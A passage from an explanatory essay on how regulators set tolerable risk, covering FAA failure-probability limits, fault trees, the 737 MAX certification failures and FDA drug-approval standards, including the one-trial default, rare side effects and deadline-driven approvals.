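The one-in-a-billion limit is the strictest of several. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* rule, which took effect in September 2024, requires manufacturers to classify failure conditions by how much harm they would do. A failure condition is a state of the aircraft, such as the loss of all hydraulic power, that one or more failures or errors could cause. The rule states the permitted probabilities in words, and FAA guidance gives the corresponding numbers.

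| Class | Typical effect | Permitted probability | Highest rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | None |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | Probable | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possible injuries | Remote | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to work reliably | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million |
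| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 1 in a billion |

These figures are approximate. For the two most severe classes, the FAA may accept a calculated rate up to three times the figure, because data on component failures are imprecise. Manufacturers need not prove that minor failures meet their figure.

Each step up in severity makes the permitted rate 100 times lower, but the scale ends with the loss of one aircraft. The FAA counts two deaths as "multiple", so a failure that would kill two people has the same limit as one that would kill 500. On the F-N lines that some regulators use for industrial sites, the permitted rate keeps falling as the death toll rises. Aviation has had little need for that, since the number of people on a plane limits how many a crash is likely to kill. Anyone who applies the one-in-a-billion figure to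 a technology that could cause much larger accidents would have to extend the scale.

The boundaries between classes are also a matter of judgement. Canada's regulator argued in 2023 that any failure that kills someone should count as catastrophic. The FAA declined to make this change, partly because it would have departed from long-standing practice and from the European definition.

### No single failure may be catastrophic

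Under a separate rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophic failure condition, however unlikely that failure is. Even if an engineer calculates that a valve will break only once in a trillion hours, the aircraft must be able to survive losing it.

A backup is useful even when a part's estimated chance of failure is one in a trillion, far below the limit, because the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 10,000 and nothing else would protect the passengers from the mistake. Adding a backup also makes the estimate easier to check. Two independent parts meet the one-in-a-billion limit on a one-hour flight if each fails about once in 30,000 hours, a rate engineers can measure in service.

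The FAA allows an exception for failures so implausible that any knowledgeable, experienced person would agree they would not occur. A manufacturer may not use a probability calculation to make that case. During the 2024 rulemaking, Airbus, Bombardier and the Canadian regulator wanted to exclude extremely improbable single failures from a related requirement for structural strength. The FAA refused, saying this would reduce safety, and Boeing supported the refusal.

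### A fault tree, and a shared cause

For complex systems, engineers often check the limit with a fault tree. They put the catastrophe at the top and work down to the combinations of failures that could cause it. They multiply the probabilities of failures that must happen together, and add them when any one failure would be enough.

Suppose two computer channels control an aircraft's tail, and either can do the job alone. The crew checks both before each flight, and each channel fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the probability of losing both during a one-hour flight is

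1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10 billion.

That is ten times better than the limit. A longer flight gives both channels more time to fail. On a ten-hour flight, the average risk per hour rises to one in a billion, so the design only just passes.

Now suppose that 1 percent of each channel's failures have a cause that disables the other too, such as a leak above the cabinet that holds them both. The probability of losing both to the shared cause is

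1/100,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 10 million per hour.

The design now exceeds the limit a hundredfold, even though each channel is as reliable as before. For the design to pass on a one-hour flight, the shared cause would have to account for fewer than about one in 11,000 failures. Even then, the design would fail the single-failure rule, because the FAA treats multiple failures as one unless the applicant can show that they are independent.

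Much of the safety work therefore consists of looking for reasons why the backups might fail together. Engineers inspect each zone of the aircraft for equipment installed too close together. They consider outside events such as bird strikes and burst tyres. They also look for errors that designers or mechanics could make in both channels. These checks don't produce probabilities, but without them engineers could not rely on multiplying the channels' failure probabilities.

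The 2024 rule added limits for failures that give no warning. In one of the FAA's worked examples, a part fails silently four times in a million hours, and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours. The FAA counts this as a 4 in 1,000 chance that the part is already broken when a flight begins. A second part has a 1 in 4 million chance of failing during the flight, and the aircraft is lost only if both fail. The combined probability is one in a billion, which satisfies the overall limit. The design still does not comply, because the rule allows at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that the first part is already broken. Checking that part every 250 hours would meet this requirement.

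The extra limit exists because an aircraft with an undetected failure is one more failure away from disaster. The fleet-wide average can look excellent even while a few aircraft fly in that state for weeks.

The FAA warns against relying on these calculations alone. If experience shows that a failure can happen, a calculated rate below one in a billion does not make the design compliant. For systems too complex to test exhaustively, including software, the FAA accepts evidence of a disciplined development process, with more rigour where a malfunction would be more severe.

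The FAA doesn't think it is feasible to calculate the probability of pilot error. Its guidance instead lets the manufacturer assume that the crew will respond correctly to a failure, provided that they can recognise the signs and the response does not overload them. The manufacturer should verify this with pilots and specialists, and in complex cases with simulator or flight tests. A fault tree can therefore combine measured failure rates for sensors with an assumption that the pilots will always respond correctly.

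### How an aircraft gets its certificate

An airliner needs approval of both its design, through a type certificate, and its manufacture, through a production certificate. FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the process into seven phases:

1. **Application.** The company briefs the FAA on the proposed aircraft and applies for both certificates. The FAA assigns a project manager and begins an initial risk assessment.
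2. **Certification basis.** The FAA fixes the set of rules that this design must meet. It writes special conditions for novel features that existing rules do not cover, and it may grant exemptions or accept a different feature that gives equivalent safety.
3. **Certification plans.** For each regulation, the company proposes the tests, analyses, inspections or simulations that it will use as evidence. The FAA decides whether they are technically sound and sets criteria for accepting the results.
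4. **Building.** The company sets up its factory and quality controls, and the FAA audits them.
5. **Testing.** The company submits its engineering data and safety assessments and tests the aircraft on the ground and in flight. The FAA checks that the prototype matches the design, oversees flight tests and makes findings on whether the aircraft complies.
6. **Design approval.** A final board confirms that the aircraft has met every requirement, and the FAA issues the type certificate.
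7. **Production approval.** The FAA issues the production certificate once the company shows that it can build the same aircraft consistently.

The second and third phases give the later tests much of their value, because both sides agree on what would count as adequate evidence before anyone has seen it. The company can't choose tests afterwards that favor its design, and the regulator can't easily raise the standard. They can agree in advance because regulators have decades of rules to draw on and a new airliner resembles the last one. Salvador's plan for approving AI models, which follows the FAA's process, would first need rules of that kind.

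The burden of proof stays with the applicant throughout. Under the statute reproduced by OpenJurist, a company that submits design data must certify that the data show compliance, or that something else makes up for any standard it has not met. The aircraft stays on the ground by default, and a type certificate alone does not authorise anyone to fly it. The textbook *Airworthiness* explains that each individual aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate.

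The FAA does not expect its approvals to catch everything, and it continues to oversee aircraft once they are in service. When it finds an unsafe condition in an approved design, it can issue an airworthiness directive, which legally requires operators to inspect the aircraft, repair it or change how they fly it. A committee that reported to the Department of Transportation (2020) counted 1,809 directives in the five years to 2017, or about one a day.

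### Who does the checking

FAA staff do only a small part of this work. The Congressional Research Service's *Delegation of Federal Aviation Administration Certification Authorities to Aviation Manufacturers* traces the current system of delegation to a 2003 law. FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005) then expanded the tasks that approved organisations could perform and let more organisations take part. A manufacturer with this authorisation runs a unit of its own employees who inspect designs and accept evidence on the FAA's behalf. AVweb's *FAA Doesnt Do Most Aircraft Certification Work*, citing a government audit, reported that manufacturers do more than 90 percent of certification work themselves.

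The case for delegation is practical. In the same five years to 2017, the FAA issued 1,127 type certification data sheets, 4,173 approvals for changes to existing designs and 10,340 new approvals for parts. The engineers who best understand a new aircraft usually work for the company that designed it, and the government would struggle to hire enough engineers with the same expertise.

But the company then pays both the people who produce the evidence and most of the people who judge it. For routine items, approval is close to self-certification. The 90 percent figure probably exaggerates the problem, because it counts tasks and most tasks are minor. That figure matters less than whether the FAA can recognise the dangerous decisions and keeps them for itself.

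### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA approved the first 737 MAX in March 2017. Two MAX aircraft crashed within 22 months of the type's first passenger flight, killing 346 people. The FAA had certified the original 737 in 1967, and the MAX was the twelfth model derived from it. Boeing therefore applied for an amended certificate, which allows a manufacturer to keep some older standards for parts of the design that have not changed.

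The MAX had larger engines, which tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already flying nose-high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counteract this. When a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. It could act on one sensor's reading even if the sensor on the other side of the aircraft gave a different one.

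Boeing classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, explains the reasoning. Boeing expected pilots to notice the moving trim wheel or the extra force on the control column, correct the aircraft's attitude, and follow an existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser. It tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser directly, without simulating the faulty sensor that might cause the movement. The test pilots therefore did not face the other effects of such a fault, which include a shaking control column and warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, repeated the pilot assessments and left the classification unchanged.

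That classification determined how much protection the system needed. The rules allow a major failure to happen 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one, and they allow a single fault to cause it. If Boeing had classified the failure as catastrophic, the dependence on one sensor would have been unacceptable.

The estimated crash rate depends heavily on the assumption about pilots. Suppose a false sensor reading triggers MCAS once in a million flight hours. To keep the resulting crashes to at most one in a billion hours, no more than one crew in 1,000 could fail to recover. If one crew in 100 failed, the crash rate would be ten times the limit.

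Three crews are known to have faced the fault before the fleet was grounded, and the NTSB examined all three flights. In October 2018, a Lion Air crew in Indonesia worked out after several MCAS activations to switch off the electric trim, and landed safely. The next crew to fly the same aircraft countered the nose-down movements more than 20 times before losing control, and all 189 people aboard died. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew apparently switched off the trim, but the aircraft was still badly out of balance and they had to keep pulling on the column. The flight data suggest they later switched the trim back on. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people aboard died.

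None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB found that Boeing's assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance, and that the guidance gave no clear direction on how to account for several alarms at once. The mistake was therefore partly Boeing's and partly the result of a weakness in the approval process.

### Why the fleet kept flying after the first crash

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive that told crews how to respond to the fault but did not name MCAS. In December 2018 the agency estimated that, without a software change, the MAX fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, or roughly one every three years. The estimate became public a year later at a House of Representatives committee hearing. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the committee, said the estimate assumed that 99 crews in 100 would react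 correctly within ten seconds.

The FAA expected a fleet that would eventually reach about 4,800 aircraft. If each flew 3,000 hours a year, one crash every three years would be about one per 43 million flight hours, a rate more than 20 times the limit for a catastrophic failure. The agency still let the aircraft fly while Boeing rewrote the software, which it expected to take some months. Officials reasoned that the warning to pilots would make the risk tolerable until then.

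The second crash came less than five months after the first. The fleet then had only a few hundred aircraft, so if the FAA's estimate had been right, the chance of another crash in that time would have been under 1 percent. The true risk was almost certainly much higher, and the most likely error was the assumption about the crews.

China grounded the MAX the day after the Ethiopian crash, and European regulators followed a day later. The FAA initially said it saw no basis for a grounding, then grounded the aircraft on 13 March. Before approval, Boeing would have had to resolve any doubt about the pilots' response. Once the aircraft was in service, the FAA wanted evidence of danger before it would stop flights, so the same doubt favoured Boeing.

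### What investigators concluded, and the 2020 reform

Investigators agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about the approval process. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blamed faulty engineering assumptions, a lack of openness at Boeing and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) highlighted the report's finding that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Department of Justice that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

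A special committee commissioned by the Department of Transportation was less critical. Aviation Week's *FAA Certification Needs Tweaks, Not Overhaul, Special Committee Says* reports that the committee made 29 recommendations but found that the FAA's process was not fundamentally flawed and that Boeing and the agency had followed it. The House staff argued that if an aircraft that met the rules crashed twice in five months, the rules needed repair. On the treatment of pilots, the House staff have the stronger argument, because the guidance allowed a classification that rested on an incomplete simulation. This does not show that delegation caused the crashes, since FAA engineers working from the same guidance might have accepted the same assumptions.

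Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The law requires manufacturers to give the FAA full information about systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must check assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates compliance decisions on critical design features. The agency also gained power over who serves in a manufacturer's delegated unit, and the law penalises supervisors who interfere with that unit's work. The FAA's 2024 guidance on system safety implements the law's instruction that applicants clearly document failure modes and pilots' response times.

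Congress kept delegation and continued to let manufacturers amend old certificates. The research organisation Mitre concluded that a time limit on amendments would bring "no clear safety benefit", according to Aviation Week's *FAA’s Amended Type Certificate Process Effective, Can Be Improved, Mitre Finds*. Mitre saw more promise in applying newer rules to the safety-critical parts of an old design.

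The law also created an expert panel on Boeing's safety culture. In its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone. The month before the panel reported, the cover over an unused door had blown out of a nearly new MAX 9 in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it. The approved design was sound, but the factory had not followed it. The FAA could not tell from its records system at that time whether a manufacturer was repeating the same faults. The agency has since tightened its supervision but kept delegation, extending Boeing's authority for three years from June 2025, according to AVweb's *FAA Extends Boeing’s Delegated Inspection Program Amid Safety Improvements*.

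### How much of aviation's safety is due to approval

Commercial flying has become much safer since regulators derived the one-in-a-billion limit. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a colleague estimated that a passenger's risk of dying on a flight fell from about 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a 39-fold improvement. The airlines' trade association counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or one per 5.8 million flights. Assuming a little over two hours per flight, that is about one per 12 or 13 million flight hours. More people died in 2025, when crashes in Washington and Ahmedabad killed 305 people aboard two airliners, but a year's death toll depends heavily on one or two crashes.

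The rate of fatal accidents from all causes is now slightly lower than the British authority's target for system failures alone. This rate can be checked, unlike the meltdown rates in nuclear power, because airliners fly close to 100 million hours a year. A rate of one in 10 million hours would produce about ten accidents a year. Nobody can check the one-in-a-billion limit for a particular failure on a particular aircraft in the same way.

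There is no accepted figure for how much of the improvement is due to approval. If system failures caused a tenth of severe accidents in the 1960s, as the British estimates suggest, eliminating all of them would have cut the accident rate by only 10 percent. The rate has fallen by more than 90 percent, so most of the improvement must have come from preventing other kinds of accident. Better pilot training, air traffic control, weather forecasting and maintenance are the obvious candidates. The numerical limits have not changed since the 1970s, so they can't explain why flying continued to get safer afterwards.

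This calculation probably undervalues approval as a whole. The FAA also approves structures and engines, and it has required terrain-warning alarms and other equipment that protects aircraft from human mistakes. Modern airliners also depend on many more safety-critical systems than those of the 1960s. The FAA introduced its numerical limits mainly to keep this growth from making catastrophic accidents more likely, and any crashes the limits prevented do not appear in accident statistics. The committee that reported to the Department of Transportation credited manufacturers, regulators, flight crews, air traffic controllers and maintenance crews together, without trying to divide the credit among them.

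Approval and accident investigation are particularly hard to separate, because investigators' findings become requirements for later designs, though sometimes slowly. In 1999, after crashes linked to the rudder of older 737s, the NTSB recommended that future airliners have a reliably redundant rudder system and be able to land safely with a jammed flight control. The FAA ordered changes to the 737's rudder within a few years, but the rule it cited as its answer to the recommendations for future designs came in August 2024.

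## How drug regulators weigh harm against benefit

The FDA has no numerical benchmark like the one in 10,000 for American reactors or the one in a billion for aviation. It approves some drugs that it expects to kill a few of the patients who take them, and rejects others that are far less dangerous. It may approve a cancer drug that kills one patient in 100 if the drug saves ten others. But a vaccine with the same death rate would kill 100,000 people if given to 10 million healthy children.

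### What "safe" means for a drug

Every drug can do harm, so the FDA takes the legal requirement that a drug be "safe" to mean that its benefits outweigh its risks. *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), the FDA's guidance for companies, explains how reviewers compare the two. They fill in a table with four rows: the disease, the existing treatments, the drug's benefits, and its risks and any ways to manage them. For each row, they record the evidence, its uncertainties and their conclusions, and then they make an overall judgement.

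The factors in the first two rows account for most of the difference in tolerated risk between a cancer drug and a vaccine. The agency tolerates less risk when safer treatments exist or when the drug is preventive and its users may be healthy. It accepts more risk, and more uncertainty about the risk, when a disease is serious and nothing else works. The tolerance depends on the use as well as the drug. The FDA even approved thalidomide in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy, with strict controls to keep it away from pregnant women.

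Patients also differ from a reactor's neighbours because they are usually the ones who stand to benefit from the risk they bear, and they can refuse it. When a drug's effects extend beyond the patient, the FDA weighs those too. For opioid painkillers it counts misuse and overdoses among people who never had a prescription, and for infectious diseases it considers transmission to others.

Some desperate patients would accept risks that the FDA won't. Suppose a drug greatly helps 10 patients in 100 and permanently injures 15, and nobody can tell in advance whom it will help and whom it will injure. The agency would probably not approve it. If a genetic test could identify the 10, the FDA could approve the drug for them alone.

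The table has no weights or passing score, so two careful reviewers could agree on every entry and still disagree about approval. This makes the FDA's risk tolerance harder to determine than a nuclear or aviation limit.

### From animal tests to the pharmacy

A company first tests the compound in animals to learn which doses are toxic and what dose to start with in people. It then sends the FDA those results and a plan for human trials. In phase 1, researchers usually give the drug to a few dozen healthy volunteers and look for a dose that people can tolerate. In phase 2, up to a few hundred patients take the drug, and researchers look for common side effects and early signs that it works. Phase 3 involves hundreds or thousands of patients. Researchers typically assign them at random to the new drug or to a placebo or existing treatment, and keep both patients and doctors from knowing who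 got which.

The company and the FDA agree on the trial's endpoints, the outcomes that will count as success. According to the AI Now Institute, they sometimes choose a surrogate endpoint, such as a shrinking tumour, because it gives results sooner than measuring survival. But a tumour can shrink without the patient living longer.

Most compounds fail during development. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas reported in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* that by the 1970s, fewer than one in ten compounds entering human trials became products. Getting a drug to market easily takes more than seven years, and a single pivotal trial (one designed to support approval) may cost $30 million to $150 million, according to Prasad and Makary (2026) in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*.

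FDA staff from several disciplines then review the application, sometimes with advice from an outside committee. If they approve the drug, they also settle the label, which states who should take the drug, the dose and the warnings. The agency can add a boxed warning, require a programme to manage a serious risk, or order further studies after the drug goes on sale. From then on, it collects reports of harm from doctors and companies, and searches electronic health records for patterns of harm that nobody has reported.

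### How often a useless drug gets through

Even if a drug does nothing, patients who take it will sometimes do better than the comparison group by luck. The usual standard counts a trial as positive only if a useless drug would do that well less than 2.5 percent of the time. (This is a "one-sided" rate because it counts only luck in the drug's favour.) For decades the FDA normally wanted two positive trials. The chance that a useless drug passes both is

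0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625, or 1 in 1,600.

That figure assumes the company ran only two trials. If it ran five on a useless drug, there would be about a 1 in 170 chance that at least two would succeed by luck, so it matters that applicants must submit all their studies. A second trial also guards against problems the arithmetic leaves out, such as a badly run hospital site or an unusual group of patients.

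In February 2026 the FDA's commissioner, Martin Makary, and Vinay Prasad, who then ran its centre for vaccines and other biological products, announced that one trial would be the new default for approval. The company must also provide confirmatory evidence, such as laboratory work on how the drug acts or data from a related disease. The legal change is limited. As Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* notes, the law has not required two trials since 1997, and single trials already supported most approvals in some fields, including cancer. The FDA may still ask for two if the drug's mechanism is vague, the trial has a weakness, or the trial measures a short-term or surrogate outcome.

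Prasad and Makary accept the arithmetic, but argue that it matters most when companies are testing inert substances. They say modern developers usually know what a drug does in the body before they begin a large trial, and that several badly designed trials can all mislead in the same way. With a drug as good as imatinib, they write, "you can see the effect from space". The FDA approved imatinib for leukaemia in 2001 based on blood counts, and national death rates from the disease later fell sharply.

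The strength of this argument depends on how many candidate drugs work. Suppose 1,000 drugs reach their final trials, half of them work, and each trial detects a working drug 90 percent of the time. If the FDA required one trial, it would approve 450 working drugs and about 12 useless ones. If it required two, it would approve 405 working drugs and almost certainly no more than one useless drug. The second trial would therefore keep out about 12 useless drugs, but it would also reject 45 working ones and delay the rest. If only 50 of the 1,000 work, requiring one trial would let through 45 working drugs and 24 useless ones, so more than a third of the approved drugs would do nothing. Imatinib doesn't help much in choosing between the rules, because a drug that effective would pass under either, and the hard cases are drugs with modest effects.

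A single trial could match the old protection if the FDA required an error rate of 1 in 1,600, but Prasad and Makary did not commit the agency to that standard.

The policy also rests on a journal article, not a new law. Because the statute allows either approach, a later commissioner could go back to two trials without asking Congress. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reported that former senior FDA officials were worried about how the agency had developed and announced the policy. According to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*, Makary had said that updates to policies and guidance could take three to six months. Prasad was already leaving the agency by April, when Troutman's *FDA Announces a Single Pivotal Trial as the New Default Standard* (2026) described the one-trial default to the law firm's clients.

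### Side effects too rare for a trial to show

Trials are much worse at finding rare harms than at showing benefits. Suppose 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no cases would be

(1 − 1/1,000)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

So the company can be 95 percent confident only that liver failure occurs in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 patients. In general, when none of *n* patients has a side effect, the 95 percent upper bound on its rate is about 3/*n*.

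Suppose the drug causes fatal liver failure in 1 patient in 10,000. A trial that gives it to 3,000 people has a 74 percent chance of showing no cases. If two million people then take it, about 200 will die. FDA treats uncertainty about rare, serious side effects as inevitable at the time of approval. Under the 3/*n* rule, a company would have to treat 30,000 patients with no cases to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000 before selling the drug.

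Dropping the second trial makes rare harms harder to rule out. Suppose each trial gives the drug to 1,500 people and no one has a particular side effect. Two trials can then rule out rates of that side effect above about 1 in 1,000, but one trial can only rule out rates above about 1 in 500. Prasad and Makary say that the agency is starting to collect better data on all drugs after they go on sale. Some of the safety evidence would then come from customers instead of trial volunteers.

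### A different error rate for each disease

The 2.5 percent standard applies equally to drugs for fatal cancers and drugs for mild rashes. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated the error rate that would do the least total harm for each disease. An earlier version by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) gives figures for 25 leading causes of death.

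The researchers start with the harm from each kind of mistake. If the FDA approves a useless drug, patients suffer side effects for nothing. If it rejects a working one, they go on suffering from the disease. The researchers score both harms from 0 for perfect health to 1 for death. Side effects score 0.07 for every drug. To score a disease, they add a year's deaths to the years patients lived with disability, weighted by severity, and divide the total by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. They also count harm during the trial, when some volunteers take a useless drug or everyone else waits for a good one. Then they assume that half of all candidates work, and look for the trial size and error rate with the lowest expected harm.

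Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71, so wrongly rejecting a drug for it does about ten times as much harm per patient as wrongly approving one, which scores 0.07. After the trial, the drug is worth approving if the chance that it works is above 0.07/(0.07 + 0.71), or 9 percent. Prostate cancer scores only 0.05, since many men live with it for years and treatments exist, so the chance that a drug for it works has to be above 58 percent.

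| Disease | US patients | Severity | Error rate with least harm | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 23,000 | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 78,000 | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Lung cancer | 290,000 | 0.45 | 14.6% | 1,373 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 185,000 | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 5.1 million | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 |
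| HIV/AIDS | 1.2 million | 0.10 | 2.8% | 2,087 |
| Diabetes | 23.7 million | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 3.7 million | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

For 20 of the 25 diseases, the best rate is above 2.5 percent. The ranges in the 2019 version are similar, at 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer. The low rates at the bottom of the table come partly from larger trials, which reduce both kinds of error and are worth running when millions of people may take the drug.

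The finding that the FDA is too lax about prostate cancer and diabetes comes from comparing the recommended chance of a false approval with the 2.5 percent chance from a single trial. Under the two-trial norm, the actual chance was 0.06 percent, far stricter than the calculation recommends for any disease on the list. Now that one trial is the default, the 2.5 percent figure is closer to the FDA's actual standard. For diabetes, that standard would now be too lax unless the confirmatory evidence at least halves the chance of a false approval.

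These figures assume that half of candidate drugs work, so the FDA shouldn't simply copy them. If only one in ten worked, the same formula and trial size would give about 8.5 percent for pancreatic cancer instead of 28. The policy itself could also lower the share that work, since an easier test would encourage companies to submit weaker drugs. Even if half the candidates do work, more than a fifth of the pancreatic cancer drugs approved at the 28 percent rate would be useless. The model counts only their side effects, not what patients and insurers would pay for them. The conclusion that regulators should accept weaker evidence for worse diseases still seems robust.

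### The drug lag

Useless drugs that a regulator approved can eventually be counted, but it is much harder to count the good drugs that it delayed, or that nobody developed because approval cost too much. The best-known attempt is the economist Sam Peltzman's 1973 study of the 1962 amendments, which required companies to prove that a drug works. According to the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, Peltzman compared what consumers gained from fewer ineffective drugs with what they lost because effective ones never reached them.

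Grabowski and colleagues counted 233 new chemical compounds on the American market in 1957–1961, 93 in 1962–1966 and 76 in 1967–1971. They cite an estimate that the cost of developing each one rose from $1.2 million to $11.5 million in the decade to 1972. Peltzman blamed the amendments for the whole fall. He put the net cost in avoidable sickness and death at $300–400 million a year, according to *Spotlight*, a 1976 profile in the libertarian magazine *Reason*. Critics of the FDA began to speak of a "drug lag".

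To get this result, Peltzman fitted a model of the demand for new drugs to data from 1948–1962, used it to predict how many would have appeared without the amendments, and attributed the shortfall to the law. Grabowski and colleagues object that the shortfall could have had other causes. Researchers may have used up the easy discoveries of the 1950s. New drugs also became scarcer in Britain, France and Germany, where the amendments did not apply. Thalidomide had also frightened doctors and companies, and the economist Stanley Lebergott thought that fewer adventurous drugs would have appeared even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing".

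The FDA first replied that only unimportant drugs had disappeared. That reply looks weak. New compounds' share of drug sales fell from 20 percent to 5.5 percent, about as steeply as their number, and the expert ratings that Peltzman used put ineffective drugs at under 10 percent both before and after 1962. (The FDA's own review of products from before 1962 was harsher, finding roughly three in ten ineffective, but it counted products rather than new compounds.)

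The amendments probably deprived patients of some good drugs, though Peltzman's method can't show how many. Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes two critics, Charles Hooper and David Henderson, who say that the 1962 law has led to deaths for six decades and would have done little to prevent the birth defects that prompted it. They have a point about the proof of effectiveness, since thalidomide's problem was safety, which the 1938 Act already covered. But the 1962 law also changed what happened when the FDA failed to decide, and that change did concern safety.

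### What happens if the FDA does not decide

The 1938 Act gave the FDA 60 days to review a drug application, so Frances Kelsey could hold thalidomide back only by repeatedly finding its application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. Since 1962, drugs have needed FDA approval before they can be sold.

The default determines which mistake an overworked agency will make. Suppose 80 applications arrive and the staff have time to examine 50. Under the old rule, companies could sell the other 30 drugs without a proper review, whereas the new rule makes all 30 wait, including the good ones.

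Human trials have the opposite default. A company may begin a trial 30 days after filing its plan unless the FDA objects. This is easier to defend than automatic approval for sale, because a trial exposes a small number of volunteers whom doctors watch closely.

From the 1970s to the 1990s, critics complained more about how long the FDA took to approve drugs than about the drugs it rejected. Congress responded in 1992 by charging companies fees in exchange for more FDA reviewers and review deadlines, which later settled at ten months for most drugs and six for urgent ones. The average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

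No law forces the FDA to meet these deadlines, and a drug isn't approved automatically if the agency misses one. The pressure to meet them is financial, because Congress has to renew the fee programme every few years, and by 2008 the fees covered about half of what the agency spent on reviewing new drugs.

### Vioxx and the drugs approved at the deadline

The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. In 2004 its maker, Merck, withdrew it because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. A large trial published in 2000 had already found more heart attacks among patients on Vioxx than among those on an older painkiller, but Merck argued that the older drug was protecting the heart. Litigation later revealed that the published paper had left out three more heart attacks in the Vioxx group.

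Trials can easily miss an increase in heart attacks, because heart attacks are common anyway. Suppose 1 percent of patients would have one during a trial, and a drug raises that to 1.5 percent. With 1,500 patients in each group, we would expect 15 heart attacks without the drug and 22 or 23 with it. Chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in ten. Yet among a million users, the same increase means 5,000 extra heart attacks.

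Vioxx was also one of the drugs that the FDA approved right at its deadline. So were the similar painkiller Bextra, the diabetes drug Rezulin and the cholesterol drug Baycol, all later withdrawn, according to *News Briefs*, a newsletter item for clinicians. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that 14 percent of drugs approved just before the deadline later had a severe safety problem (a withdrawal or a boxed warning), compared with 3 percent of others.

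The FDA found errors in their data. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter admitted missing four or five warnings but said the agency's own records had missed many more. He revised the figures to 15 percent of 88 drugs (about 13) and 5 percent of 226 (about 11). The difference is too large to be due to chance alone, but with numbers this small, a few disputed warnings can change its size considerably.

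Drugs approved after the deadline, which were part of the comparison group, don't seem to have had as many problems as those approved at the deadline. This is evidence against the explanation that the riskiest drugs are approved at the deadline because difficult applications take longest. If that were the reason, the drugs approved later should have had at least as many problems.

In a follow-up study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues found the same pattern with more measures of harm. They suspect that the damage happens in the last weeks of a review, when officials work out warnings and plans for managing risk. FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disagreed, arguing in *Time Enough for Safety* that the study had ignored obvious confounding factors and still contained data errors.

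Evidence from other countries supports the idea that haste does harm, but suggests that Congress's deadlines are less to blame. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before major holidays. Drugs approved in those surges later had more reports of hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths. *FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects* (Becker's Hospital Review) reported that the legal deadlines did not explain the pattern in the United States. An FDA spokesperson said that before the 1992 law almost 40 percent of approvals came in December, and that approvals have been more evenly spread since.

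Drugs approved in a hurry to meet deadlines are probably somewhat more dangerous, but the deadlines may still be justified. Patients got good drugs more than a year sooner, and Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge in their 2012 paper that this could outweigh the harm.

### Why officials fear one mistake more

When a drug like Vioxx injures people, the victims and their families know what to blame. They can sue, and reporters can find the official who signed the approval. If the FDA delays for a year a drug that would have prevented 5,000 deaths, those deaths look like any others from the disease, and nobody can tell which patients the drug would have saved. Alexander Schmidt, then head of the FDA, said in 1974 that he could not find a single case in which a congressional committee had investigated the agency for failing to approve a drug, while hearings about approvals were too frequent to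 count.

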